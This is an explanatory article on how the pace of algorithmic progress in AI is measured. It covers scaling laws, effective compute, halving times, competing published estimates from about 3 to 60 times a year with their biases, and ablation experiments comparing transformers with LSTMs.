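# The pace of algorithmic progress in AI, and planning when future methods are unknown

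## What algorithmic progress is and how it is counted

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is any change in algorithms, data or training technique that gives more capability from the same amount of computation. Around 2017 and 2018, for example, the field replaced the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Better ways to filter the web pages on which models train are a less visible example. Because so much of the gain comes from data, some authors prefer the name software progress. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks these gains on a page called *AI software progress*, which uses both names.

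The pace of algorithmic progress is not settled. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, reports that published estimates of the yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability range from 3-fold to 60-fold. The estimates differ partly because data are limited and partly because people use the same name for different quantities.

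### Training compute, pretraining and loss

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and training compute is the number of FLOP used to produce a model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard approximation for training compute, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A language model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

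Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. Post-training then shapes what the model can do with what it has absorbed. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that post-training teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and harmless assistant, among other things.

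Loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. As Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence*, the model assigns some probability p to the token that actually comes next at each position, and the surprise at that token is −log₂(p) bits. The surprise is one bit for a token with probability 1/2 and four bits for a token with probability 1/16. The loss is the average surprise over the whole text. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. A loss of 3 bits corresponds to a perplexity of 2³ = 8, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The loss is also almost exactly the number of bits per token that a computer needs to store the text with the model's help, which is why Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, can describe pretraining as training a compressor.

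Developers compute loss on a fixed set of text that they keep out of training. For example, OpenAI recently published the losses of 13 of its models on a dataset drawn from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyse these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Losses are harder to compare between companies. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a different dataset, or a different way of cutting text into tokens, changes the score.

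Loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 and 149 for them and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the effect for 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The study used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. At a fixed pretraining loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the pace of the best open models. Whether the same share holds for the leading closed models is unknown.

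### The scaling law and the shifted curve

For a fixed method, loss falls with training compute in a regular way. The simplest formula for the relation, a scaling law, is

L = E + A·C^(−a)

L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. A·C^(−a) is the part of the loss that compute can remove. The constant A sets the size of this part, and the positive exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

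Ho and colleagues start from a longer version of the formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where A/N^α is the error due to the model's limited size and B/D^β is the error due to the limited amount of data. If a developer always splits the budget between N and D in the best proportion, the two terms shrink together and the equation simplifies to the short formula, with a new constant and a = αβ/(α + β).

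When the exponent a is small, lowering the loss by adding compute alone takes very large increases in compute. If a were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would reduce the removable part of the loss by 11%, and halving that part would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), draws the effect of a better method as a leftward shift in the curve of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis. The horizontal distance between the old and new curves is the compute-efficiency gain, the factor k by which the new method cuts the compute needed to reach any given level of capability. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls it a "compute multiplier". In his example, a multiplier of 2 means that a score of 40% on a coding task costs $5 million instead of $10 million, and a score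 of 60% costs $50 million instead of $100 million.

In the formula, a gain of k means that the new method with compute C does as well as the old method with compute k·C:

L = E + A·(k·C)^(−a)

Effective compute is the amount of compute that a reference year's methods would need to match a training run. It equals k·C, where C is the run's physical compute and k is the efficiency of its methods relative to the reference year's. A run of 10^25 FLOP with methods four times as efficient has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer also triples the physical compute, effective compute rises to 12 × 10^25 FLOP. Forecasters multiply hardware growth by algorithmic progress in the same way.

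All of this assumes that the two curves are parallel, so that k is the same everywhere along them, but they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning that their gain grows with training compute, so the measured gain depends on where one measures it. In an earlier note, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), Ho observes that the choice of performance threshold can change an estimated halving time by a factor of ten. Ho also asks which is larger: the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match 2024 results, or the compute that 2024 methods save when matching 2020 results. The two factors are equal if the curves are parallel, but the first is larger if the gain grows with scale, because it is measured at the higher level of performance.

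### Converting yearly factors into halving times

Some authors state the rate of progress as a yearly factor and others as a halving time. Let g be the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed result falls in a year. After t months the requirement has fallen to g^(−t/12) of its starting value. Setting that equal to one half and solving for t gives

halving time in months = 12·ln 2 / ln g

and, in the other direction, g = 2^(12/h) for a halving time of h months.

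| Yearly factor g | Halving time (months) | Total gain after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | 16.0 | 13 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 32 |
| 2.83 | 8.0 | 181 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 243 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 100,000 |

Progress rates of 3 times and 10 times a year have halving times only four months apart, yet after five years the totals differ by a factor of about 400. Error ranges should therefore be converted to yearly factors too. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to published results and found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a yearly factor of 2.8, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. Some papers, such as *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), use doubling times for effective compute, which are equivalent to halving times for required compute.

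### Four kinds of improvement under one name

The compute-efficiency gain directly measures **how much less compute is needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance**. In the classic example, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. By 2019, they needed 44 times less, with fewer passes through the training images and fewer operations per image. Similar comparisons are still used. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the company Magic reports that it matched the open base model DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer FLOP.

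**Higher capability at the frontier** is a different achievement, since a method that reproduces old results with less compute may not improve the best model. One example is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and needed 3% of the teacher's training compute. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold if only the small model's training is counted, but the teacher had to exist already. Epoch AI notes that if the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities without giving access to anything better at 10^25 FLOP. Effective compute, as defined above, does not work as a measure for such models.

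**More efficient use of a finished model** concerns inference, the computation a model performs each time it answers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates inference compute from training compute because inference compute determines how much work a given stock of chips can do once a model exists. Inference efficiency can improve while the compute needed for training stays the same. It can also worsen as training comes to need less compute, because reasoning models get some of their ability from writing out long workings before they answer.

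**Abilities that no earlier method gave at any affordable scale** fit the arithmetic worst. Solve the scaling law for the compute that an old method would need to reach a loss L:

C = (A / (L − E))^(1/a)

As L approaches the old method's floor E, the compute that method requires grows without limit, and below E no amount is enough. For example, a predictor that sees only the previous word can't get below such a floor however large it becomes, but a predictor that sees the whole page can. Even well above the floor, the formula may imply that a 10^25 FLOP run matches a 10^31 FLOP run of the old method. Nobody could have done the larger run, so the millionfold gain is an extrapolation that no experiment can check.

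Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, excludes several of the best-known advances from the efficiency count, among them training from human feedback, long reasoning at inference time, and models that handle images as well as text. Byrnes also thinks methods that let a model take in much longer documents are very important, but does not know how to quantify them. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, argue that model design has contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, since big training runs are prone to numerical breakdown and to running out of memory. An efficiency factor measured on small models would not capture most of that contribution.

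Tadepalli illustrates the difference between efficiency and capability with a human comparison. If research output depended only on total effort, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and the same doubt applies to many cheap copies of a weak model.

### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

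Two rates follow from these distinctions. Frontier progress is how fast the best models improve, and catch-up progress is how fast it gets cheaper to match a level that some model has already reached.

Catch-up progress is much easier to observe than the contribution of algorithms at the frontier. Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, notes that measuring catch-up progress takes only release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring the contribution at the frontier requires estimating how good today's largest run would have been with the methods of an earlier year. Observing this directly for 2012 methods would have required someone in 2012 to run a vastly larger training job than anyone did. Researchers instead train a family of small models with the old method and extrapolate the curve, so the estimate is only as good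 as the extrapolation.

Catch-up may be faster because followers can distil the leader's model or train on text it generates, and they know that the goal is reachable. Scher also suggests that algorithms could count for more at the frontier, because if extra compute brings rapidly diminishing returns there, a better method replaces a very large amount of it. Scher is unsure how strong that effect is on practical tasks, as opposed to loss.

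Algorithmic gains at the frontier can be much smaller than reductions in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes frontier advances mainly to training compute, which grew by a factor of close to 5,000 over the period studied, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry added a factor of 7.5. Over the same period, the compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. This last figure is relevant to concerns about existing capabilities spreading to small groups, but it doesn't measure how fast new capabilities appear.

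### Method space

Method space is the set of all architectures, training procedures, data recipes and ways of running a model that could produce AI systems. It includes methods that nobody has tried or even thought of.

We cannot infer from the speed of AI progress how much of the space of possible methods remains unexplored. Measured algorithmic progress can be fast even when researchers are exploring few new ideas. Byrnes imagines a world that switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changes nothing except the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, the usual statistics would record algorithmic progress every year, even though nobody had a new idea after the switch.

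A slowdown would also not show that few methods remain to be discovered. Many improvements to a given method have hard limits. For example, a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time, and engineers cannot store a number in less than one bit. Progress on that method must slow as developers approach such limits, but the slowdown is little evidence about methods that work on different principles. Byrnes, who expects a successor to today's language models, argues that researchers tend to get close to the efficiency ceiling of any one approach quite quickly. If he is right, a long run of steady gains and a sudden jump to something unfamiliar could both lie ahead, and the jump would not show up in the yearly factor g beforehand.

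## Estimating the yearly rate from published models

Researchers first measured the rate of algorithmic progress in image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reported a 44-fold saving in compute between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 times a year. Erdil and Besiroglu later fitted a statistical model to published image classifiers and found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months (95% interval 4 to 25 months), a faster rate of about 2.5 times a year.

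Most estimates for language models start from a list of published models, with the release date, training compute and some measure of capability for each. Researchers estimate how much improvement the extra compute should have produced and attribute the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this procedure to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists cannot explain by more labour or capital. Researchers who overestimate the effect of compute will therefore underestimate the effect of better methods, and vice versa.

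### A worked example with two models

OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020 and gpt-oss-20b, a small model with public weights, in August 2025. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that the two models took about the same training compute, yet gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects.

To turn the difference in scores into a rate, Ho looks at how MMLU scores rise with pretraining compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. From that relation one can read off the compute that a model of the older kind would need to match gpt-oss-20b. Dividing this by the compute that gpt-oss-20b actually used gives the total gain R. The releases were 5.2 years apart, so the yearly factor is

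g = R^(1/5.2)

If the total gain R were 400, the yearly gain g would be 3.2. Ho estimates a yearly gain of 2 to 5 times, which corresponds to a total gain of 37 to 4,300 times.

The GPT models in the comparison came out in different years, so their scores rose partly because OpenAI's methods improved. Crediting the whole rise to compute makes R too small. On the other hand, gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, so some of its score comes from extra computation during the test. The result is still close to other estimates of this kind. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a 2025 survey, gives a usual range of 2.5 to 3.5 times a year at fixed performance on text prediction, MMLU, and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA.

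### A scaling law with a time term

Ho and colleagues did the calculation for many models at once. They took the longer scaling law from the previous section, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, and let the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data grow by a constant percentage each year:

L = E + (A/N^α)·e^(−u·t) + (B/D^β)·e^(−v·t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and u and v are the rates at which better methods shrink the two error terms. A developer with the old methods could shrink the first term just as much by multiplying N by e^(u·t/α). Effective parameters therefore double every T_N = α·ln 2/u years and, by the same argument, effective data double every T_D = β·ln 2/v years. Training compute is about 6ND, so the two growth rates add up, and the doubling time T for effective compute follows from

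1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, for instance, effective compute would double every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text. For 231 of these models, dating from 2012 to 2023, they had the size, amount of training data, date and score that the equation requires. They used at most three models from any one paper, so that a series of near-identical models would not count as independent evidence. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by repeatedly leaving out one model, fitting each version to the others and predicting the missing result. The version they preferred accounted for about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. It had no floor E, because the data were too noisy to estimate one.

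In this version, the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

The interval is too narrow because it leaves out uncertainty about which version of the equation is right. When Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best versions, the halving time was 7.8 months, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI reports a later calculation with updated data that left the central estimate at about 3 times a year and widened the 95% interval to between 1.5 and 64 times.

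One reason for the uncertainty is that compute and methods improved together. Extrapolating the fitted rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain from methods of about 22,000 times, while physical compute grew about a million times. The dataset contains no direct example of even a 10,000-fold saving. It was also not enough to determine what form the progress took. Versions of the equation in which the exponents α and β changed over time, so that the curve became steeper instead of moving sideways, predicted the held-out results almost as well. Controlled training experiments, the subject of the next section, are better suited to that question.

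Fitting one equation to all the data has an advantage over comparing models at a single level of performance, because it in effect averages over the levels. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* explains that Erdil and Besiroglu adopted this approach because their direct comparisons gave such different answers at different levels. However, it requires a lot of data and relies on a formula that is unlikely to be exactly right.

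### Whitfill's objection: laboratories differ

The equation above assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this assumption is plainly false and could greatly bias the estimate in either direction.

If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, their models have a low loss for both reasons, but the equation has no term for the quality of each laboratory's methods. The fit then attributes too much of the improvement to data, which makes the exponent β too high. The yearly growth of effective data is v/β, so the estimated rate of progress is too low.

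The opposite can also happen. A laboratory with better methods may be able to release the leading model after training on a modest amount of data, while a rival with worse methods has to compensate with scale. The estimate of β is then too low, and the estimated rate of progress is too high. Whitfill finds both possibilities plausible and doesn't claim to know which dominates.

To see how large the error could be, Whitfill ran a simulation using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data. Whitfill generated artificial losses with a known rate of progress of 45% a year and hidden differences between laboratories. The standard fit estimated 16.5% a year when better methods were paired with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they were paired with less (a correlation of −0.5). The size of the error depends on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

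Real evidence also comes from experiments that hold the method fixed and vary only the scale. They put β at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit put it at about 0.04. If this bias explained the whole gap, the fitted growth rate would be about nine times too high. Applying that correction to all of the measured progress would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years and reduce the yearly factor from 2.7 to about 1.1.

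That is a worst case. Whitfill's calculation covers only the data term, and Whitfill calls it a first pass because the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. Even so, Anson Ho has since described the objection as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The example of GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b makes a rate as low as 1.1 times a year hard to believe, since it would imply a total gain of only 1.6 times over five years. But the interval of 5 to 14 months clearly understates the uncertainty of an estimate based on the statistical model alone.

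### Learning the effect of compute from model families

One way around the problem is to measure the effect of compute within a model family. Developers often train models of several sizes with the same algorithms and data, so the differences between them come almost entirely from scale.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took this approach. They first combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score S per model, by the method that Epoch AI also uses for the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

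S = m·ln C + q

where C is training compute, m is the number of points gained from more compute, and q is the quality of the model's methods. The estimate takes two steps:

1. Within a family q is constant, so the slope of S against ln C gives m. Three generations of Meta's Llama models (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1) had enough data, and their average slope was 0.168.
2. With m known, subtracting m·ln C from a model's score leaves q. Among the most capable models of their time, q rose by 0.297 points a year.

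If q rises by 0.297 each year, a developer can reduce ln C by 0.297/0.168 = 1.77 and still get the same score. The compute needed for that score therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, per year.

The estimate depends almost entirely on m. The Llama 2 slope of 0.20 gives a rate of 4× per year, and the Llama 3.1 slope of 0.12 gives 20×. A lower slope raises the estimate because it both leaves more of the improvement to be explained by methods and makes each point of improvement equivalent to more compute. Together, the three model families are consistent with anything from 1× to 50× per year. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs from its predecessors, but they kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it.

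They also tried other ways of separating the effects of compute and better methods. Estimating m from all models with known compute, instead of from families, gave 2.7 times a year (95% interval 1.1 to 6.5). That figure is probably too low, because later models had better methods as well as more compute, which makes compute look more powerful than it is. An ordinary regression of the score on compute and release date together gave 20 times a year (7 to 40). Because compute and methods improved together, broadly the same scores can give an estimate of about 3 or 20 times a year, depending on how the analyst separates their effects.

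*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applied the same idea to a more practical measure, a model's time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time, as estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Within the Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, the horizon grew roughly as compute to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute made it 2.8 times longer.

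In round numbers, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 3.3 a year. That growth would require effective compute to rise by a factor of 3.3^(1/0.454), or about 14, each year. If physical training compute grew about fourfold, better methods supplied the remaining factor of about 3.5. The paper's own fit also gives a factor of 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37.

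Unlike the 2024 estimate, this one includes some of the gain from post-training. But the slope comes from only two model families, and one of them, Llama 3.1, was the outlier in the Rosetta Stone analysis. Whitfill and colleagues urge caution about applying the slope to other models.

### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

The second method needs no formula for the effect of compute. Scher used it in December 2025 to measure catch-up progress:

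1. Choose a level of capability.
2. Go through the models that reach this level in order of release, and keep each one that used less training compute than all the earlier ones.
3. Plot the compute of these record-setters against their release dates, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and fit a straight line. Its slope is the yearly fall in the compute required.
4. Repeat for other levels and combine the slopes.

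Scher used models from March 2023 to September 2025, with capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and compute figures mostly from Epoch AI. By the median slope, the compute requirement fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted toward the levels with better data gave a factor of 57, which Scher rounds to 60. At these rates the compute requirement halves every two to three months.

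As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about one eleventh of the training compute and scored higher on most tests. An elevenfold reduction in compute over that period is equivalent to a 47-fold reduction per year, and accounting for the higher scores would raise the estimate.

The individual lines are fragile, however. Each rests on two to eight models, and the slopes range from 2 times a year at one capability level to 30,000 times at another. At the level of 40 index points, leaving out a single record-setter can move the estimate to anywhere from 9 to 17,000 times a year. The method also magnifies errors because it selects the model that used the least compute at each level. If someone underestimates a model's compute by a factor of ten, that model becomes a record-setter and changes the slope. An early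 version of Scher's analysis gave about 200 times a year because a few compute figures were wrong.

A critic objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, largely determined the result. Their developers, Meta and xAI, are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. If an inefficient model is the first to reach some level of capability, the next efficient model to reach it looks like a breakthrough. The critic suggested reporting two rates instead, one for catching up with Llama or Grok and one for catching up with the more efficient GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

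Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16, and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. High slopes also appeared at capability levels that involved neither model. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong but noted that the average had fallen a lot for removing what was in effect one data point, Grok 3. The critic still considered the method unreliable because its results varied so widely.

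Scher and the critic made similar predictions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had reached an index score of 65.9 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later the lowest-compute model to score 65 would need about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23, about a thirteenth. They disagreed about how much of such a fall counts as algorithmic progress, given that later models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks and use more computation per answer. Scher's overall estimate, which takes other studies into account, is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

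Ho, Denain and colleagues had already tried almost the same method in an appendix. Their estimates ranged from 2 to 400 times a year across capability levels, with a median of 10, and they trusted these estimates less than their main one. They give an example of how the method can fail. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, the yearly rate would be 5^12, or about 244 million times.

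Scher's figures don't directly contradict the statistical model's estimate of a factor of 3 per year. They cover a later period, include post-training and measure catch-up progress.

### Errors in the underlying data

All these methods require knowing how much compute went into each model, and **the leading companies rarely disclose it**. Analysts either estimate the figure from indirect evidence or leave the model out. Scher's main analysis omits OpenAI's o1 for this reason. It was probably the first model at Grok 3's level and may well have used less compute. If so, including it would make the line for that level less steep. Leaving out closed models also leaves the least data on the companies whose progress is of most interest.

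**Distillation** makes the compute figure misleading even when it is accurate, because the figure usually leaves out the larger model's training. Whether to include distilled models depends on the question. Scher includes them because a follower can use existing models to save compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded them from their main analysis because they wanted to know what a given amount of compute achieves at the frontier. Including them lowered the estimate only from 6 to 5 times a year. That is somewhat reassuring, but developers often don't say whether they used distillation, and training on text generated by other models causes the same problem and is even harder to detect.

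**Tuning to benchmarks** makes progress look faster than it is. Developers can train a model on material that resembles the test, and test questions can leak into the training data. A later model may then use less compute to match an earlier one's score without matching its general ability. The choice of benchmarks can have a similar effect. Artificial Analysis's index includes tasks that require software tools, which hardly any developers trained for in 2023. Anson Ho thinks correcting for this kind of error should lower the estimates only slightly, because models carry over much of what they learn to other tasks, but does not know how to quantify the correction.

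**Missing data on post-training** can bias an estimate in either direction. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues measured only pretraining, so it understates total progress. Scher's capability scores reflect post-training, but the compute figures mostly leave it out, so gains from post-training compute can be mistaken for algorithmic progress. Scher thinks the omission is minor because post-training took less than 10% of the pretraining compute for the vast majority of the models, though not for Grok 4. The omission matters more as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning.

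Reasoning models complicate these estimates because they do more computation per answer. In Scher's Qwen comparison, the newer model wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the benchmarks, and the older one wrote 8.5 million. Scher estimates that the newer model was roughly ten times more expensive to test, although it was far cheaper to train. A measure based on training compute alone leaves out the added testing expense and counts the whole increase in score as algorithmic progress.

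### What falling prices measure

The price of using a model is public even when its training compute is not. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected current and past prices for running benchmarks and found that the price of a given level of performance fell by 5 to 10 times a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. To remove these effects, they looked only at models with public weights and divided by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall, which they attribute to algorithms, was about 3 times a year. Tadepalli puts this figure at 3.2 times for the GPQA Diamond benchmark, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

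This is an estimate of inference efficiency, which a developer can improve by using more training compute to train a smaller model for longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that reducing inference compute by a factor of ten requires between ten and a hundred times more training compute. Although old capabilities have become cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models rose by 3 to 18 times a year, as models grew and wrote longer answers.

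*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the price estimate beside Ho and colleagues' 8-month halving time and a guess by Dario Amodei of Anthropic of about a 4-fold improvement a year. The three halving times lie between 6 and 8 months, but their agreement is weaker evidence than three measurements of one quantity would be. The price estimate concerns the cost of running models, Ho and colleagues' estimate concerns pretraining them, and Amodei's figure is an executive's informal guess.

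### The estimates side by side

The table gives each rate as the factor by which the required compute falls in a year. For Gundlach and colleagues, and largely for Tadepalli, this is the compute needed to run a model.

| Source | Evidence | Method | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 231 language models, 2012–2023, pretraining only | Scaling law with a time term | 3 | 1.8–6.3 (95%); 1.5–64 with updated data |
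| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Scores on 38 benchmarks, models up to 2025 | Slope from three Llama families | 6 | 1–50 across families |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | METR time horizons, 2019–2025 | Slope from two model families | 3.5 | 2–37 (95%) |
| Scher (2025) | Index of ten benchmarks, 2023–2025, catch-up progress | Line through the cheapest models | 16 (median) to 60 (weighted average) | 2–200 (80%), around an overall guess of 20 |
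| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Prices of open models | Price fall after removing hardware gains | 3 | 1.5–6.8 (90%), GPQA Diamond only |
| Anson Ho, Epoch AI (February 2026) | All of the training-compute studies above | Personal judgement, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
| Tadepalli (October 2026) | Four earlier estimates | Weighted average | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

Anson Ho's best guess of 10 times a year is higher than the statistical models' estimates because it covers all of training, including post-training, where gains have recently been large (a later section covers the effect of reasoning models). Ho reviewed the flaws described above and still concluded that progress of several times a year is likely, because different methods, individual cases such as gpt-oss-20b, and statements from AI companies all support that conclusion. But the methods share much of their data and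 many of their weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence for "several times a year" than for any particular number. Ho acknowledges this, saying the guess could change from day to day.

Work from the second half of 2026 has mostly recombined these results. *The Closing Window*, from August, takes its range of 3 to 60 times a year from Ho and colleagues, Anson Ho and Scher. Tadepalli's October estimate of 2.5 times a year is a weighted average of older ones. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the inference-price figure, because the argument depends mainly on inference efficiency, and splits the rest equally among the 8.4-month halving time for language models, the nine-month halving time for image recognition, and an estimate of 1.1 times a year for improvements whose benefit does not depend on scale. Without that last estimate, and with the other weights scaled up to compensate, the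 average would be about 3 times a year.

The estimates in the table use historical data that end in 2025 or earlier, so none of them reflects the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed.

The choice between these numbers greatly affects a forecast. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from more spending and 3 times from algorithms to get growth in effective compute of about 11 times a year, which it rounds down to 10 to be conservative. It also cites an estimate of about 6 times a year for the algorithmic gains of modern models. With Anson Ho's figure of 10 times a year for algorithms instead of 3, effective compute would grow by about 38 times a year, and after three years the total would be about 37 times what it would be with 3.

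## Experiments that separate data, architecture and scale

The statistical estimates attribute to better methods whatever progress compute doesn't explain, so they can't show which methods were responsible. Researchers can find out by training models with controlled combinations of old and new components and comparing the compute each model needs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested architecture this way in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, revised in November 2026. Patel and Han tested both training data and model design. All of these experiments are small. The largest used about 10^19 FLOP, roughly ten million times less than a frontier training run.

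### Reverting one part at a time

In an ablation, a researcher removes or reverts one component of a system to see how much it contributed. Gundlach's team started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped individual components for older ones, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They calculate loss with natural logarithms, so a model with a loss of 5.3 has a perplexity of about 200, which is weak.

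| Component | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | From after each layer's main computation to before it | 1.87 |
| Optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters during training | SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Position encoding, which marks where each token stands in the text | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function, the nonlinear step inside each layer | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
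| Learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are over time | Several common schedules | Under 1.05 |

These gains are smaller than those reported in the papers that first proposed the components. Gundlach's team noticed the same pattern in the wider literature, where inventors report larger gains than later researchers do when they use the invention as one of several baselines.

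The gains also don't multiply. The team built a "retro" transformer that combined the old activation function, normalisation, position encoding and schedule. Multiplying the gains measured separately predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times more efficient, but the measured gain was 1.33. The team attributes this to parts from the same era suiting each other. A Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so testing it in a modern car would overstate the modern engine's advantage.

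To reach a loss of 5.3, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the complete modern transformer. For improvements it did not test, the team took rough estimates of efficiency gains from other papers: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks), 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including these, the total gain is less than 100-fold, whereas the trend fitted by Ho and colleagues implies 22,000-fold.

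### Two changes whose gain grows with scale

Gundlach's team then tested whether scale could explain the missing factor. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can directly access every earlier token in its window. The team trained both at eight widths on the same web text, with equal effort spent on tuning each. The transformers had up to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs up to 11 million.

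The transformer's advantage grew with size, from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3, which a transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4, which takes about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. (The first version of the paper, from 2025, had 6.3 and 26.) The modern and retro transformers, however, improved with size at almost the same rate as each other, and so did transformers trained with the two optimizers.

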